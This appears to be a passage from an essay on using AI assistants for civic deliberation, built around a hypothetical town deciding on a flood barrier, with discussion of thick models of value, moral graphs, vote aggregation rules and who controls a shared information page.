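A town could have all these designs and still ask its residents the wrong questions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that information about what people value gets lost as it moves up through institutions. For example, someone wants meaningful connection, a platform records this as engagement, its managers see daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. A perfectly obedient AI system would only help each institution pursue the wrong target faster. The paper therefore proposes aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time.

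Proponents of "thick models of value" criticize two common ways of describing what people want. A ranking of preferences doesn't show whether a choice came from conviction, habit or social pressure. Free text such as "be helpful" or "family values" can mean almost anything. Thick models instead record what people care about, along with the reasons and social practices behind it.

One example is the *moral graph*. A chatbot interviews people about a hard choice and asks what they would consider when making it. Participants then compare the values expressed in these answers, judging whether someone who moved from one to another in that situation would become wiser. These judgements form a network showing which values people tend to regard as wiser. In a trial, a representative sample of Americans addressed questions such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion.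 Of the participants, 89% agreed that the process and result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. Oliver Klingefjord, who led that work, is also a main contributor to *Full-Stack Alignment*.

In the flood town, an agent that recorded only preferences would note that the birdwatcher opposes the barrier and perhaps estimate a price for dropping that opposition. An interview about values might reveal that the birdwatcher cares about the marsh staying wet in the nesting season, and an engineer could design the barrier to allow that.

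Edelman and colleagues also propose changing how people pay for assistants. An intermediary would negotiate for thousands of users and pay the provider according to how much the assistant had improved their lives by their own standards. A provider might then earn more by helping users take part in local life than by keeping them chatting. But measuring that benefit would mean collecting intimate information about people's lives. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

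### From first notice to decision

The town could combine several of these designs over five weeks.

In the first week, the council publishes a one-page notice with the forecast, the price of 2,000 euros per household, the expected saving of 5,000 and the date of the vote. Every assistant delivers the page unchanged. The shopkeeper's assistant adds a note on cash flow, while the tenant's shows only two lines. Three days later, all the assistants and the noticeboard outside the town hall show that about 900 households have received the page. Because that number is public too, residents can assume their neighbours know it.

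In the second week, residents check the facts. The parent points out that the flood map omits the road to the school. People on both sides of the argument rate the correction as useful, and the council adds it to the page. Meanwhile, short interviews about what people value reveal the birdwatcher's concern for the nesting season.

In the third and fourth weeks, residents join tables of ten and write their own opinions, with help from their assistants if they want it. The shopkeeper's assistant drafts a case against the levy but mentions that most of the table would accept the levy if small shops could pay over three years. After the statements from different tables are combined, two plans remain. One follows the original line, while the other sets the barrier further back, spares half the marsh and costs 2,200 euros per household. Under its closing rule, the group's assistant leaves the choice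 to a meeting in the town hall, where people can see who else has come.

In the fifth week, the residents vote in person, and their agents may not vote for them. The plan that spares the marsh wins. The council collects the levy from everyone, which removes the temptation to let others pay.

Residents keep control over how their assistants explain the plan, what they themselves argue and how they vote. They can no longer block the notice or avoid paying if they lose the vote. Some steps have much stronger evidence than others. The discussions at the tables resemble the Habermas Machine experiments, but no one has tested the whole sequence. If attendance is poor and only 150 people join the tables, the two plans reflect the views of those 150, and the assistants should report that number as prominently as the plans.

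### Who writes the common layer?

Whoever writes the page that every assistant must deliver gains power over the whole town. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,500 people consulted a biased AI system while writing about issues such as fracking and the death penalty. They largely adopted its position, even when researchers had warned them about the bias. An error in the common page would push everybody the same way, whereas errors in a thousand separately tuned briefings might partly cancel out.

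The software that combines people's views also gives its designers power. Suppose four residents give a statement 9 out of 10 and a fifth gives it 1, while all five give a compromise 6. A rule that maximises the total score picks the first statement, with 37 points against 30, while a rule that protects the least satisfied person picks the compromise. The designers' choice of rule therefore decides the result, though few residents would notice. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Palomo Hernández's argument that such choices build in a particular idea of what deliberation is for, and cites Volpe's view that aiming for consensus may itself conflict with free discussion.

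Krier responds to worries about power by arguing that competition lets users leave a provider whose agent serves them badly. This works fairly well for personal assistants but not for the common page, which is useful only because everyone gets the same one. If each household could switch to a rival version, the town would again lack common ground.

A better approach is to keep the common layer small and checkable. It can list facts that people can verify, such as a date, a price or a river level, without having to recommend anything. But the choice of facts still matters. A council that lists the cost of a flood barrier but not the cost of raising the houses has already narrowed the debate.

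Residents could also share the writing. Tessler and colleagues suggest a process modelled on Community Notes, the feature on X that lets users add context to posts. Participants would challenge factual claims, and the system would show everyone the notes that won broad agreement. This would make it harder for one faction to control the page, but a large faction could keep out a true fact it dislikes.

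Openness also helps. The same paper proposes showing people how the system expects them to rank each statement, so they can correct any errors. Experience with Habermolt suggests that few people would do this, so the town would also need journalists or opposition councillors to check the predictions on everyone's behalf.

Finally, a few companies' default settings already influence what millions of people hear, without any notice or vote, and leaving out an official common layer wouldn't change that. Residents can at least read the council's page, argue about it and vote out the councillors who wrote it. But under a government that nobody can remove, a message that every assistant must deliver would be a propaganda channel, and people would be safer with assistants that could refuse to deliver it.
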